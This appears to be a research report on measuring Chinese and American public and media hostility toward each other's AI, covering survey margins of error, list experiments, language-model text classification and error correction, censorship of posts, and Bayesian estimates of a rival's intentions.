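| Tsinghua University | 1–11 July and 5–11 September 2025 | 2,000, online | Favourability of 2.38 out of 5 |
| Carter Center and Emory University, pilot | 7 July to 15 August 2025 | 1,428, survey panel | 37 out of 100; 61% see a threat |
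| Carter Center and Emory University, full wave | 27 October 2025 to 1 January 2026 | 2,506, survey panel with quotas | 34 out of 100; 73% see a threat |
| Chicago Council and Carter Center | 25 April to 16 June 2025 | 1,002, telephone | 83% say it is not friendly |

*Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, comes closest to measuring hostility toward a rival's AI. Respondents rated how threatening 17 challenges were to China. About 60% rated strategic competition with the United States a high or very high threat, and 44% said the same of "technological blockade and decoupling". The figures were 34% for the use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields and 30% for uncontrolled general or superhuman AI. The blockade responses presumably reflect resentment of American chip controls rather than of American AI. Asked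 for the most important factor in relations with the United States, only 8% of respondents named technological competition, while 52% named economic and trade interests.

The Carter Center, an American nonprofit, and Emory University asked people how far they agreed that the United States "constitutes a threat to China's national security" (translated from the Chinese). *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports that 73% agreed in the latest wave, most of whom cited Taiwan or trade. In the same survey, 68% saw technological innovation as a common interest of the two countries. Reading the 73% as hostility to American AI would ignore that result.

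Whether the Chinese public is hawkish, meaning ready to use force or pressure, depends a good deal on the action. Tsinghua found that 85% favoured reciprocal trade measures when the United States raises tariffs, and that 76% would accept overseas military bases even if this meant greater losses. The question about bases included the words "when necessary", though, which makes it harder to say no. On visas, the Carter Center and Emory found that 40% favoured matching American restrictions, 32% favoured leaving China's policy alone and 28% favoured attracting more Americans.

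The survey evidence suggests that the Chinese public is much more willing to retaliate than to start a conflict. In the telephone survey reported by Smeltz and Dong, only 15% wanted China to concentrate on limiting American power, while 23% chose cooperation alone and 61% chose a mixture of the two. *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) describes a public without a settled view on using force against Taiwan. *Sovereignty, Security, & U.S.-China Relations* (Zeller, Sexton and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier survey by the same group, which found some support for military coercion elsewhere in Asia. But most respondents to that survey also thought peaceful relations with the United States were important for China's economy.

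### Nine countries on military AI

For third countries, the best comparable data are about military AI in general. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents judged six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and human control. Fully autonomous lethal force got the least support in every country.

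Hawkish respondents were more favourable to military AI, although belief in AI's benefits was a stronger predictor. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had expected. One possible reason is that they think their country can't do without such a dangerous technology. Alarm about AI is therefore an unreliable sign that someone wants restraint.

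The study measures trust in major powers but has no question about a particular rival's programme. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more likely to support military AI. General views of the US and China are easier to find. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew survey results from three dozen countries. These results could matter to a government choosing whose AI to buy, but they don't show whether respondents had AI in mind.

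### Telling a change from noise

The margin of error is wider for a change between two surveys than for either survey alone, because chance affects both. If the surveys are the same size, the margin for the change is √2, or about 1.4, times that of one survey. The table assumes a share of about 50%, and its right-hand columns use the design effect of 1.77 that Smeltz and Dong report for the Chinese telephone survey.

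| Respondents per wave | One wave | Change | One wave, design effect 1.77 | Change, design effect 1.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±4.4 | ±4.1 | ±5.8 |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±3.1 | ±2.9 | ±4.1 |
| 3,500 | ±1.7 | ±2.3 | ±2.2 | ±3.1 |

With two ordinary surveys of 1,000 people, a rise from 50% to 54% could easily be due to chance. Even if opinion on every question stayed the same, about one question in 20 would show a change beyond the margin of error. A pollster who asks 50 questions and publicises the two largest shifts may therefore be publicising random variation.

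Several recent changes in American opinion are too large to be explained by sampling error. The share preferring cooperation with China rose from 40% to 53% in a year in the Chicago Council's surveys. Democrats' support for the high-tech sales ban fell from 78% to 56%. Even if each survey included only 700 Democrats, the margin of error for that change would be about 5 points. A Pew Research Center survey of 3,507 adults in March 2026 found that 27% viewed China favourably, 6 points more than a year earlier. That rise is also well beyond chance if the earlier survey was about as large. Hostility toward China in general has thus softened since 2024, at least among Democrats and independents. No American pollster has yet asked an identical question about China's AI often enough to show whether alarm about it has softened too.

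A smaller change in Chinese opinion is much less certain. On 12 May 2025, during the telephone survey, China and the United States announced a trade agreement. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports that the share who thought trade with the United States strengthened China's security rose from 68% before the announcement to 74% afterwards. The overall figure was 71%, which implies that about half the interviews fell on each side. With 500 people in each half and the survey's design effect, the margin of error for the change is about 7.5 points. The Chicago Council writes that the announcement "boosted" these views. That may be right, because answers to several other questions also moved, but the 6-point rise is too small to show it on its own.

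The share of Chinese respondents who saw the United States as a security threat rose from 61% to 73% in the Carter Center and Emory surveys. The formula gives a margin of error of about 3 points, or 4 with the telephone survey's design effect, so sampling chance is a poor explanation. But the formula assumes random samples, while these surveys used quotas, and the earlier one was a pilot. If the survey company drew on somewhat different volunteers the second time, that could explain part of the rise.

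Tsinghua's results seem to contradict this trend, because its favourability score for the United States rose from 1.85 in 2024 to 2.38 in 2025. Both may be right, since Tsinghua had finished its interviews by mid-September and the Carter Center and Emory found their increase in hostility after that. But Tsinghua also added neutral options to some questions in 2025, which can create an apparent trend where opinion hasn't changed. For example, 49% of its respondents called the world safe, 33% were neutral and 18% called it unsafe. Leaving out the neutral answers raises the unsafe share to 27%. Tsinghua adjusted its older figures to allow for the new options, but nobody can know how earlier respondents would have used them.

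### Experiments on arms-race messages

Researchers test whether talk of an arms race makes people more hostile by giving randomly assigned groups different texts and then asking them all the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large enough difference in their answers can be attributed to the texts.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the best-known experiment of this kind on 2,000 Americans in 2018, and GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* presents the results. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short articles:

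- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official.
- The race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then judged two statements. One called for more investment in military AI, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race", and the other for cooperation with China, even if the United States had to give up some advantages. The correlation between the answers was only −0.05, so people's views on cooperation barely predicted their views on military investment. Still, only 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured the investment, so stating the costs made it less common to want both.

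The articles changed little, and the only clear effect was that the Musk article reduced agreement with military investment. GovAI gives the reduction as 27% but does not say in that passage what it is a percentage of. It seems more likely to be a modest fall of 0.27 points on the agreement scale, since a fall of 27 percentage points would be remarkable for a few sentences of text.

Even that effect may be due to chance. Three articles and two statements give six comparisons, and six independent tests have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. The Hawking article was similar to Musk's and gave the same warning about war, but had no clear effect. This makes a chance result more believable, although Musk may have been more persuasive.

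Gallup found in 2025 that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked respondents to suppose that other countries had developed them first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. This is a comparison of two questions, not a randomised experiment, but the 14-point rise in support suggests that a rival's conduct matters more to people than a general warning about races. The belief that a rival is ahead could therefore raise support for these weapons even if it is wrong, and a third of Americans already believe that China is ahead.

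Tsinghua's 2025 survey included a randomised test of how news about trade with the United States affected ratings of the country. People who read no news rated it 40.7 out of 100 on average. The average was 35.3 after negative news, 48.1 after positive news and 49.8 after neutral news. If each group had 500 people and individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about 3 points. The 5.4-point fall after negative news would exceed that margin, but the 1.7-point difference between the positive and neutral groups would not. Surprisingly, neutral news raised ratings about as much as positive news did, possibly because Chinese readers expect coverage of America to be hostile and so see a plain report as favourable. It is unknown how long any of these effects lasted, and none of the news concerned AI.

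### Candour and the list experiment

In China, respondents may also worry about who will see their answers. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs lists self-censorship among the difficulties of polling there, along with sampling and the closed media environment. When official policy is critical of the United States, cautious respondents may hide any admiration for the country, in which case direct questions would overstate hostility.

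Respondents do not all repeat an official line, however. Yawei Liu of the Carter Center argues that the answers show Chinese views to be "vibrant and varied", according to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (2026). NORC, the research organisation that conducted the telephone survey, reports that 21% of respondents named American restrictions as the biggest contributor to China's economic outlook, while 19% named youth unemployment and 15% named debt in the property sector. The last two subjects are awkward for the government, so at least some people were willing to mention such things to a stranger. A question about loyalty to the Communist Party would be a harder test of candour.

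A list experiment lets people answer such a question without revealing their own view. Researchers split the sample randomly. The control group sees, say, four harmless statements, and each person reports only how many they agree with. The treatment group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "China should share AI safety research with the United States even if officials object". Nobody says which statements they agree with. The estimate is the difference between the group means:

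share agreeing with the sensitive statement = mean of treatment group − mean of control group

If the control group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the treatment group with 2.5, the treatment group's extra statement accounts for the difference of 0.4, so about 40% of people agree with it. If only 20% agree when asked directly, another 20% seem to be hiding their opinion.

The method assumes that the extra statement does not change how people count the others, and that people count truthfully. Anyone who agrees with all five statements loses the protection, since a count of five shows that they agree with every one.

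The list experiment is also imprecise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each group has 500 people, the margin of error on the 40% estimate is about 12 points. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of 3 points. The list experiment would need about 16,000 people to match that.

The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, who are not involved in the Carter Center's surveys, published such experiments on China in 2024. More than 90% of respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but support was between 50% and 70% in the list experiments. The researchers consider this range an upper limit, because some people may not trust that the list format protects them. They also estimated that fear of repression keeps about 40% of citizens from joining protests against the regime. They recommended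 that scholars stop using direct questions to measure political opposition in China.

The main objection is that people may undercount when a list gets longer, whatever the extra statement is about. Suppose 90% of people support the party, but those with the longer list undercount by 0.2 statements on average. The estimate would be 70%, even though nobody had hidden anything. Researchers can test for this with a placebo list, whose extra statement is false for practically everyone. The two means should be equal, and if the longer list has the lower mean, the gap shows the undercount.

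Timothy Frye and colleagues ran this test in Russia and reported the results in 2023. Their ordinary lists made Vladimir Putin look 10 to 20 points less popular than in direct polls, but their placebo lists showed undercounting that could explain much of the gap. They called their findings ambiguous and could not say for certain how popular he was, though on balance the results were consistent with the polls. The same error could explain part of the gap that Carter, Carter and Schick found in China, but it would have to be unusually large to explain all of it, since their estimates are at least 20 points below the direct answers.

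Their result also can't simply be subtracted from Chinese hostility toward the United States. Admitting to liking America is usually less dangerous than criticising the party, so people probably hide their views of America less. A list experiment about American AI could test this, but none seems to have been published.

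## Measuring hostility in media, online posts and official statements

Surveys have so far revealed little about what people in China think of American AI. But Chinese newspapers, officials and internet users comment on American technology every day, and researchers can collect what they write, including texts from decades ago. These writers are not a random sample of the public, however, because editors print what they or their government want printed, and most people never post about foreign policy.

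Intelligence agencies analysed foreign media long before computers. The US government set up a service to monitor foreign radio in 1941. On 6 December that year, its analysts reported that Radio Tokyo had become more hostile and, unlike in earlier periods of tension, was not appealing for peace. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. The analysts had noticed a real change, but the tone of the broadcasts did not show where or when Japan would attack. After the war, the political scientist Alexander George compared American analysts' inferences from German propaganda with captured German records. Most of the inferences he could check were right, and he argued that a single revealing statement, read in context, could be more informative than a word count.

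### From newspaper articles to a monthly index

Researchers now mostly count, because they have far more text than anyone can read. A project on hostility toward American AI in Chinese newspapers, for example, would have seven steps:

1. Choose the newspapers and keep the same ones throughout, so that adding a title doesn't look like a change in attitudes.
2. Collect every article that mentions American AI.
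3. Define hostility in a coding guide, with examples and rules for doubtful cases.
4. Have two or more people label a random sample of articles without consulting each other.
5. Train a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) on some of these labels, or give a language model the coding guide as its prompt.
6. Compare the program's answers with labels that nobody used in step 5.
7. Run the program on every article and calculate the hostile share for each month.

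Step 2 usually starts with a keyword search, which should be broad. *The AI-GPR Index* (Iacoviello and Tong, 2026) measures geopolitical risk in three American newspapers. Its keyword search kept the 4.6 million of 8.5 million articles that contained at least one word such as "missile" or "embargo". The paper's language model found some geopolitical risk in only 0.9% of 2,000 discarded articles. A search for "American AI" would do much worse, because it would miss articles that mention only OpenAI or Nvidia.

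The coding guide has to separate dislike of a country, fear of its AI and support for measures against it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments, has a design that would suit this. It codes whether a speaker sees a threat or an opportunity separately from the response the speaker wants, such as regulation or investment, and one speech can have several codes. The language model that labelled the speeches did not receive the speaker's party or the researchers' hypotheses, so neither could directly influence its labels.

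Other guides put different attitudes in one category. *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging* (2026) has a category for tweets that portray the West as immoral and hostile, which includes tweets that present China as a victim of Western policies. A complaint about chip export controls would fit this category even if the writer admired American chips.

People often disagree about such labels. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. In a task from research on Chinese state media, the three judged whether 100 texts were about "Western dysfunction". Each pair agreed on 89% of the texts on average. But fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, so much of this agreement could be due to chance. Two people who each marked a tenth of the texts at random would be expected to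 agree on 82%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

A better guide can improve agreement. In another task, on an adversary's domestic politics, clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases raised alpha among the three from about 0.27 to 0.64.

The choice of total in step 7 also affects the result. If a newspaper doubles its coverage of American AI and 10% of that coverage remains hostile, the hostile share of everything it prints roughly doubles. Dividing by the number of articles about American AI therefore tracks the newspaper's tone, while dividing by all its articles tracks how much hostility its readers see.

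### Word lists, trained classifiers and language models

The oldest automated method is to count words from a list. *To Love or to Loathe* (2015) used 4,790 negative words to calculate a newspaper's yearly "China Friendliness Index":

index = 25 − 300 × (negative words ÷ all words)

If 4% of the words in a newspaper's China coverage are negative, the index is 13. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the count includes negative words no matter whom they are about, so an article that defends China against American "threats" and "hostility" would lower the score.

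A classifier learns from labelled examples and can take context into account. *Large-scale Quantitative Evidence of Media Impact on Public Opinion toward China* (2020) describes one that was trained on human labels and then scored 267,907 New York Times articles from 1970 to 2019. Such a classifier needs new labelled examples when the subject changes, and articles from before 2020 contain very little about chatbots or chip bans.

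A language model needs only written instructions to score articles. Iacoviello and Tong gave GPT-4o-mini a definition of geopolitical risk and asked it to score articles from 0 to 1, which cost about $450 for 4.5 million articles. When they checked the results against human scores, 13.3% of the articles the model flagged were false positives, compared with the 21% they cite for an earlier keyword search. The improvement is believable, but the two checks covered different newspapers and years, and Iacoviello and Tong tested their own method.

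Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) published an unusually detailed test on Chinese political text in *Cross-Platform Short-Video Diplomacy*. They collected comments about China–US relations from TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin, and labelled 1,000 from each country by hand as negative, neutral or positive. The table shows how well two models, Qwen-Plus from the Chinese company Alibaba and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, classified the Chinese comments.

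| Labeller | Correct labels | Comments called negative |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 40.1% |
| Qwen-Plus, basic prompt | 70.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen-Plus, improved prompt | 71.5% | 50.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, basic prompt | 79.0% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, improved prompt | 88.4% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, trained on labelled comments | 76.3% | 40.3% |

The most accurate model overstated the negative share by more than five percentage points. The version trained on labelled comments mislabelled nearly a quarter of them but got almost the right share, because its mistakes happened to cancel out. Wei and colleagues chose the most accurate model, which makes sense for studying individual comments but not necessarily for estimating the overall negative share.

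With the basic prompt, Qwen-Plus also gave no usable label for 1.5% of the Chinese comments, which the researchers recorded as "censored". This share is small, but the missing comments may well be the most political.

These models are now old. Nakamura and colleagues tested 13 models, the newest from April 2026. In the seven tasks where people agreed most, alpha averaged 0.61 among people and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between people and every model except the oldest. In the other seven, it averaged 0.28 among people and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between people and the same models. Recent models therefore seem about as reliable as graduate students working only from written instructions, without training or practice on the tasks. A trained team might still do better. Agreement also doesn't prove that people or models are right, since both can misread the same sarcastic post in the same way.

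Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some texts are ambiguous. If 90 of 1,000 articles are clearly hostile and another 60 could be read either way, the hostile share is between 9% and 15%.

### Correcting a total for classifier error

Two rates describe a classifier's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of hostile texts that it flags, which is the same idea as the detection rate for smuggled chips. Specificity is the share of other texts that it correctly leaves alone. A researcher who has estimated both from hand-labelled texts can correct the observed share:

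true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 12% of posts as hostile and has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share is (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.85 − 0.05), or about 9%. In a set of 10,000 posts, 875 would be hostile. The classifier would correctly flag 744 of these and wrongly flag 456 others, for a total of 1,200 flagged posts.

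The correction also changes trends. If the flagged share rises from 12% to 15%, an increase of 25%, the true share rises from 8.75% to 12.5%, an increase of 43%.

When hostile posts are rare, a small error in specificity can greatly change the estimate of their true share. If specificity is estimated at 95% from 500 hand-labelled posts that are not hostile, the margin of error is about two percentage points. In the example, the true share would be 6.4% with a specificity of 93% and 11% with a specificity of 97%.

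A classifier can also be accurate for one set of texts and badly wrong for another. In Iacoviello and Tong's check of 1,050 articles, the model flagged 30.0% as carrying risk and a person flagged 30.4%. The published figures imply a sensitivity of about 86% and a specificity of about 94%. At those rates, the model would flag nearly 10% of the articles in a newspaper where only 5% carried any risk. Researchers who compare Chinese and American media should therefore check the classifier separately on each.

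A search can also undercount relevant texts when they are rare. The earlier keyword search flagged 3.3% of articles, and 79% of those were correct. Of the articles it did not flag, 2.6% should have been flagged. Because nearly all the articles were unflagged, the missed ones amount to 2.5% of the total, almost as many as the search correctly found. Iacoviello and Tong put the true share at about 5.1%.

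Changing the model partway through a series would create a false trend. On the same 1,050 articles, GPT-4o found some geopolitical risk in 26% and GPT-5 found it in 33%.

### What the existing indices count

Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello published the best-known index of this kind in 2022. It uses the earlier keyword search, which counts articles that combine words for conflict with words for danger, such as "war" near "threat". Iacoviello and Tong's version adds up the model's scores for each day and divides the total by the number of articles published. Both indices measure danger in the world as a whole, so the invasion of Ukraine raised them sharply.

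The index in *US–China Tensions* (Rogers, Sun and Webster, 2021) is closer to the subject. It tracks articles in ten American newspapers that mention both countries, a contentious issue and a phrase indicating confrontation. It peaked in March 2020, when President Trump was blaming China for the coronavirus. In *U.S.-China Tension*, Rogers, Sun and Sun (2024) describe a later version that uses seven newspapers. This version moves with the share of bills in Congress that they class as anti-China, which suggests it captures the political mood in Washington fairly well. But it includes no Chinese newspapers, so it can't measure Chinese hostility.

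Researchers at two central banks have tried to separate different kinds of tension. *Geopolitical risk* (Alonso-Alvarez, Bukina and colleagues, 2026) provides indices of how each country perceives threats from particular regions, including China. *Measuring geoeconomic tension* (Ioannou, Prioriello and Durrani) applies language models to European newspapers in their local languages and distinguishes geoeconomic from geopolitical tension. Chip export controls would presumably count as geoeconomic.

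Event databases record actions instead of tone. GDELT, the best known, uses software to extract from news reports who did what to whom. Pang, in *GDELT US-China Bilateral Events Database*, presents 1.77 million interactions between the two countries from January 1979 to April 2026. Each has a score from −10 for extreme conflict to +10 for close cooperation. PKU Analytics Lab for Global Risk Politics' *Risk Analysis* turns these events into a monthly index:

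index = 100 × (material conflict + 0.5 × verbal conflict) ÷ all events

Material conflict means actions such as sanctions, and verbal conflict means threats or accusations. With 1,000 material and 2,000 verbal conflicts among 10,000 events, the index is 20. Removing 2,000 cooperative events raises it to 25, even though neither country has done anything more hostile. A month without routine diplomatic meetings can therefore look more hostile than it was.

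None of these researchers describes a separate series for AI. Analysts could build one by keeping only articles that mention AI, but the monthly counts would be small. If a newspaper prints 40 relevant articles in a month, four hostile ones make 10% and six make 15%, so two more hostile articles, perhaps by the same columnist, could look like a surge.

### How officials and journalists describe the other side's AI

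*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), the largest comparison of AI coverage, used language models to extract the lesson implied by each of 12,924 news articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were more cautious than the rest, but most of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for North American news being more negative in general. The study doesn't measure hostility toward a rival directly, but anyone comparing hostility across countries needs a similar baseline, such as how the same newspapers write about other foreign industries. All the articles were in English, so those from China may differ from what Chinese readers see.

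Studies of official statements are less systematic. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) compiles public statements by officials of both countries on the most powerful AI and its worst dangers. Because the statements were chosen by topic, the collection shows what positions exist but not how common hostility is. *MDAF* (2026) has a more rigorous scheme for policy toward China in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It records each policy's attitude and subject and the level of government that announced it, which helps distinguish a minister's decision from a backbencher's speech, but it covers China policy in general. No published study seems to have applied one coding guide to what both governments say about each other's AI, so most of the evidence consists of selected quotations.

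American politicians in both parties talk openly about an AI race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in AI, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell also spoke of winning. In June 2026 Senator Jim Banks called the contest a "moral race" against the country's "biggest adversary", in a report posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Such language is now so common that it may no longer reveal much about hostility. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes a committee chairman's reference to an "AI arms race with China" as routine and quotes another Republican who worried that the words were losing their impact.

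Chinese officials more often present the rivalry as a matter of self-reliance or unfair treatment. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China must master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of AI's "unprecedented risks". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* treats this as battlefield rhetoric, although the passage it quotes doesn't name the United States. According to the German broadcaster DW, state media have promoted the message that China "does not pursue technological blockades". Readers will easily recognise this as criticism of Washington, but a program that searches for "race" or "adversary" would miss it. A coding guide based only on American speeches would undercount Chinese hostility.

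*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the race narrative is promoted almost exclusively in the West. This argument fits the difference in vocabulary, but Xi's instructions on chips show that a government can avoid the word "race" and still compete.

Word lists can also misclassify quotations. In July 2026 an official Chinese newspaper published Liang and Hu's *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026), a reply to the House committee chairman Brian Mast. According to the article, Mast called America the "superhero" of global AI and China the "supervillain". A word list would count "supervillain" as Chinese hostility, although Liang and Hu were objecting to the term. The coding guide should require labellers to record who holds each attitude and toward whom.

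Even a correctly labelled statement may reflect what the speaker wants rather than what they believe. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that some Americans who warn about China are sincere, but that others want government contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments. In China, state media show what the government wants people to hear. In 2026 People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States (Tian, 2026, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). The commentary, which followed agreements between the two governments, is good evidence that Beijing wanted a friendlier tone, but not that Chinese officials had become less worried about American AI.

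Small changes in such newspapers are easy to over-interpret. Lingua Sinica, which counts headlines in People's Daily, reports that an apparent drop in Xi's media appearances led to speculation that he was losing power. Its analysts thought it was too early to tell.

### Censored, fabricated and promoted posts

Social media posts seem closer to public opinion, but in China the government removes some and writes others. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts produced the foundational evidence of both practices. For a 2013 paper, they downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites soon after the posts appeared and later checked which had been removed. Censors left much criticism of the government online but removed posts about events that might lead to street protests. The researchers confirmed this in a 2014 experiment by submitting their own posts to 100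 sites.

If the same pattern holds for foreign policy, an angry post about Nvidia will probably stay online while a call to protest outside the American embassy is deleted. A researcher who collects posts months later would miss some of the strongest hostility.

*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) estimates that the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year nationwide. The estimate is based on leaked emails from one Chinese district's propaganda office, which contained nearly 44,000 posts written to look like the work of ordinary people. Most of the posts praised China or the Communist Party, and almost none insulted foreign countries.

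Such posts would make the public look less hostile than it is. Suppose 120 of 1,000 genuine posts about a new chip ban are hostile. If officials add 500 cheerful posts about Chinese achievements, the hostile share falls from 12% to 8%. On average the effect would be tiny, because King and colleagues estimated that only about one post in 178 on commercial sites was fabricated. But the posts came in bursts, often at politically sensitive times, when researchers are most likely to be measuring opinion. King and colleagues also extrapolated the national figure from a single district's data, which is now more than a decade old.

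*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) cites a TechCrunch report on a leaked database, which indicated that China had built a system using language models to find politically sensitive posts. A language model can recognise a forbidden subject even when the writer avoids the obvious words, so censors may now remove posts that keyword filters once missed. The 2013 findings may therefore understate how much is missing today.

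Platforms also influence which posts researchers find. Wei and colleagues took some of their search terms from Douyin's and TikTok's suggestions. After discarding irrelevant material, they kept 338,209 comments from 2019 to 2024. Their chosen model labelled 45.6% of the Chinese comments about the United States as negative, compared with 11.4% of the American comments about China. Correcting for the model's overcount would lower the Chinese figure to about 40%, which still leaves a large gap.

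Much of that gap may come from what people were discussing. Almost half the American comments were about culture, education and similar subjects, and the examples include someone learning Chinese and someone praising a song. Chinese users wrote more about economic power and technology. Users who comment on videos are also unlike the general public. Of the American comments, 42% were positive, but only 27% of Americans viewed China favourably in Pew's March 2026 survey.

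"Negative" is also a broad label. Only 3.8% of the Chinese comments were hateful, and the other negative ones were criticism or complaints. The study's closest topic to AI is technological competition, where typical comments were about iPhones and Huawei phones.

The regional results from Wei and colleagues need care because their paper contradicts itself. They compared hostility across China using each commenter's province, which Douyin has had to show since 2022. They write in their discussion that poorer provinces were more negative about the United States, but in their conclusion they state both this and the opposite in consecutive sentences.

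## Inferring a rival's intentions from purchases and attitudes

Governments count a rival's chips and study its public's attitudes mainly to learn what the rival will do, but neither shows this directly. The rival's intentions are its leaders' plans, which they may share with very few people.

### Capability and intent

A company that bought chips for a search engine could let a weapons laboratory use them without moving them, so even a complete inventory would not establish their purpose. Capability is a poor guide to hostility, even when it consists of weapons. Britain and France each have more than 200 nuclear warheads, yet the United States worries far more about North Korea, which has fewer.

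Intent can also change much faster than capability. A large data centre takes a year or more to build, while a leader can change plans in a day. Cautious planners therefore prepare for what a rival could do. If both sides plan this way, each sees the other's precautions as threatening.

Public hostility is an unreliable sign of a rival's intentions, because it can rise while leaders are looking for a deal. In the Carter Center and Emory surveys, the share of Chinese respondents who saw the United States as a security threat rose to 73% in a wave that began in late October 2025. That same month, Xi Jinping met President Trump in South Korea, and Beijing then agreed to halt the flow of fentanyl ingredients to North America, according to the annual threat assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026).

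The buyer's identity and stated purpose are better evidence of intent than chip counts or polls. A military unit's request for software to detect American ships reveals more about a rival's plans than a video platform's chip order, even if the platform buys a thousand times as many chips as the unit.

### Public opinion as a predictor of policy

Political scientists disagree about how much public opinion affects foreign policy in democracies. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy between 1935 and 1979. When both changed, they moved in the same direction about two-thirds of the time. Politicians may have been responding to voters, or they may have persuaded voters first.

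In an experiment published in 2020, Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo described a hypothetical military crisis to members of Israel's parliament and varied what they said about public opinion. The members were more willing to use force when they read that the public supported it. This is good evidence that public opinion can influence politicians, although the members faced no consequences for their hypothetical answers.

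Lawrence Jacobs and Page reached a more sceptical conclusion in 2005. They compared the foreign policy views of American officials with those of the public, business leaders, experts and unions over nearly three decades. Business leaders seemed to have the most influence, followed by experts, and the public had little or none.

Chip policy fits the sceptical account better. In July 2025 about two-thirds of Americans supported a ban on selling sensitive technology to China, but five months later President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips there. Nvidia had lobbied hard for access to the Chinese market, and few voters choose a president based on chip licences. Public opinion probably matters more for decisions that voters notice, such as going to war.

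Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, but they have reason to fear nationalist protests that could turn against them. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), Jessica Chen Weiss compares two crises with the United States. The Chinese authorities allowed large protests in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them in 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided. Weiss argues that allowing protests can make China's resolve more believable, because backing down would then hurt the government, while preventing them makes it easier to compromise.

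In an experiment published in 2018, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested whether the Chinese public would punish its leaders for backing down in a territorial crisis. Some justifications, such as an appeal to China's peaceful identity, made respondents noticeably more willing to accept backing down. A hostile public may therefore constrain Beijing less than it seems, especially since the government controls most of the news about a crisis. On this evidence, public hostility should change an estimate of Chinese intentions only slightly.

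### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how large the shift should be. Its simplest form uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

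Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a country has a covert military AI programme. The odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The analyst then learns of a large chip purchase. If 60% of countries with such a programme would make this purchase and 20% of countries without one would too, the likelihood ratio is 3. Surveys also find hostile opinion, which the analyst considers 1.2 times likelier if the programme exists. Multiplying 1/19 by 3 and then by 1.2 gives odds of about 0.19. Dividing these odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of about 16%.

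| Evidence counted | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.053 | 5% |
| Purchase | 0.158 | 14% |
| Purchase and hostile opinion | 0.189 | 16% |
| The same, with the purchase counted twice | 0.568 | 36% |
| The same, with the purchase counted three times | 1.705 | 63% |

The last two rows show a common error. Suppose a newspaper and an intelligence agency both report the purchase after hearing about it from the same trader. An analyst who treats the reports as separate evidence multiplies by 3 twice and more than doubles the estimate. A third report based on the trader's account would make the programme seem more likely than not.

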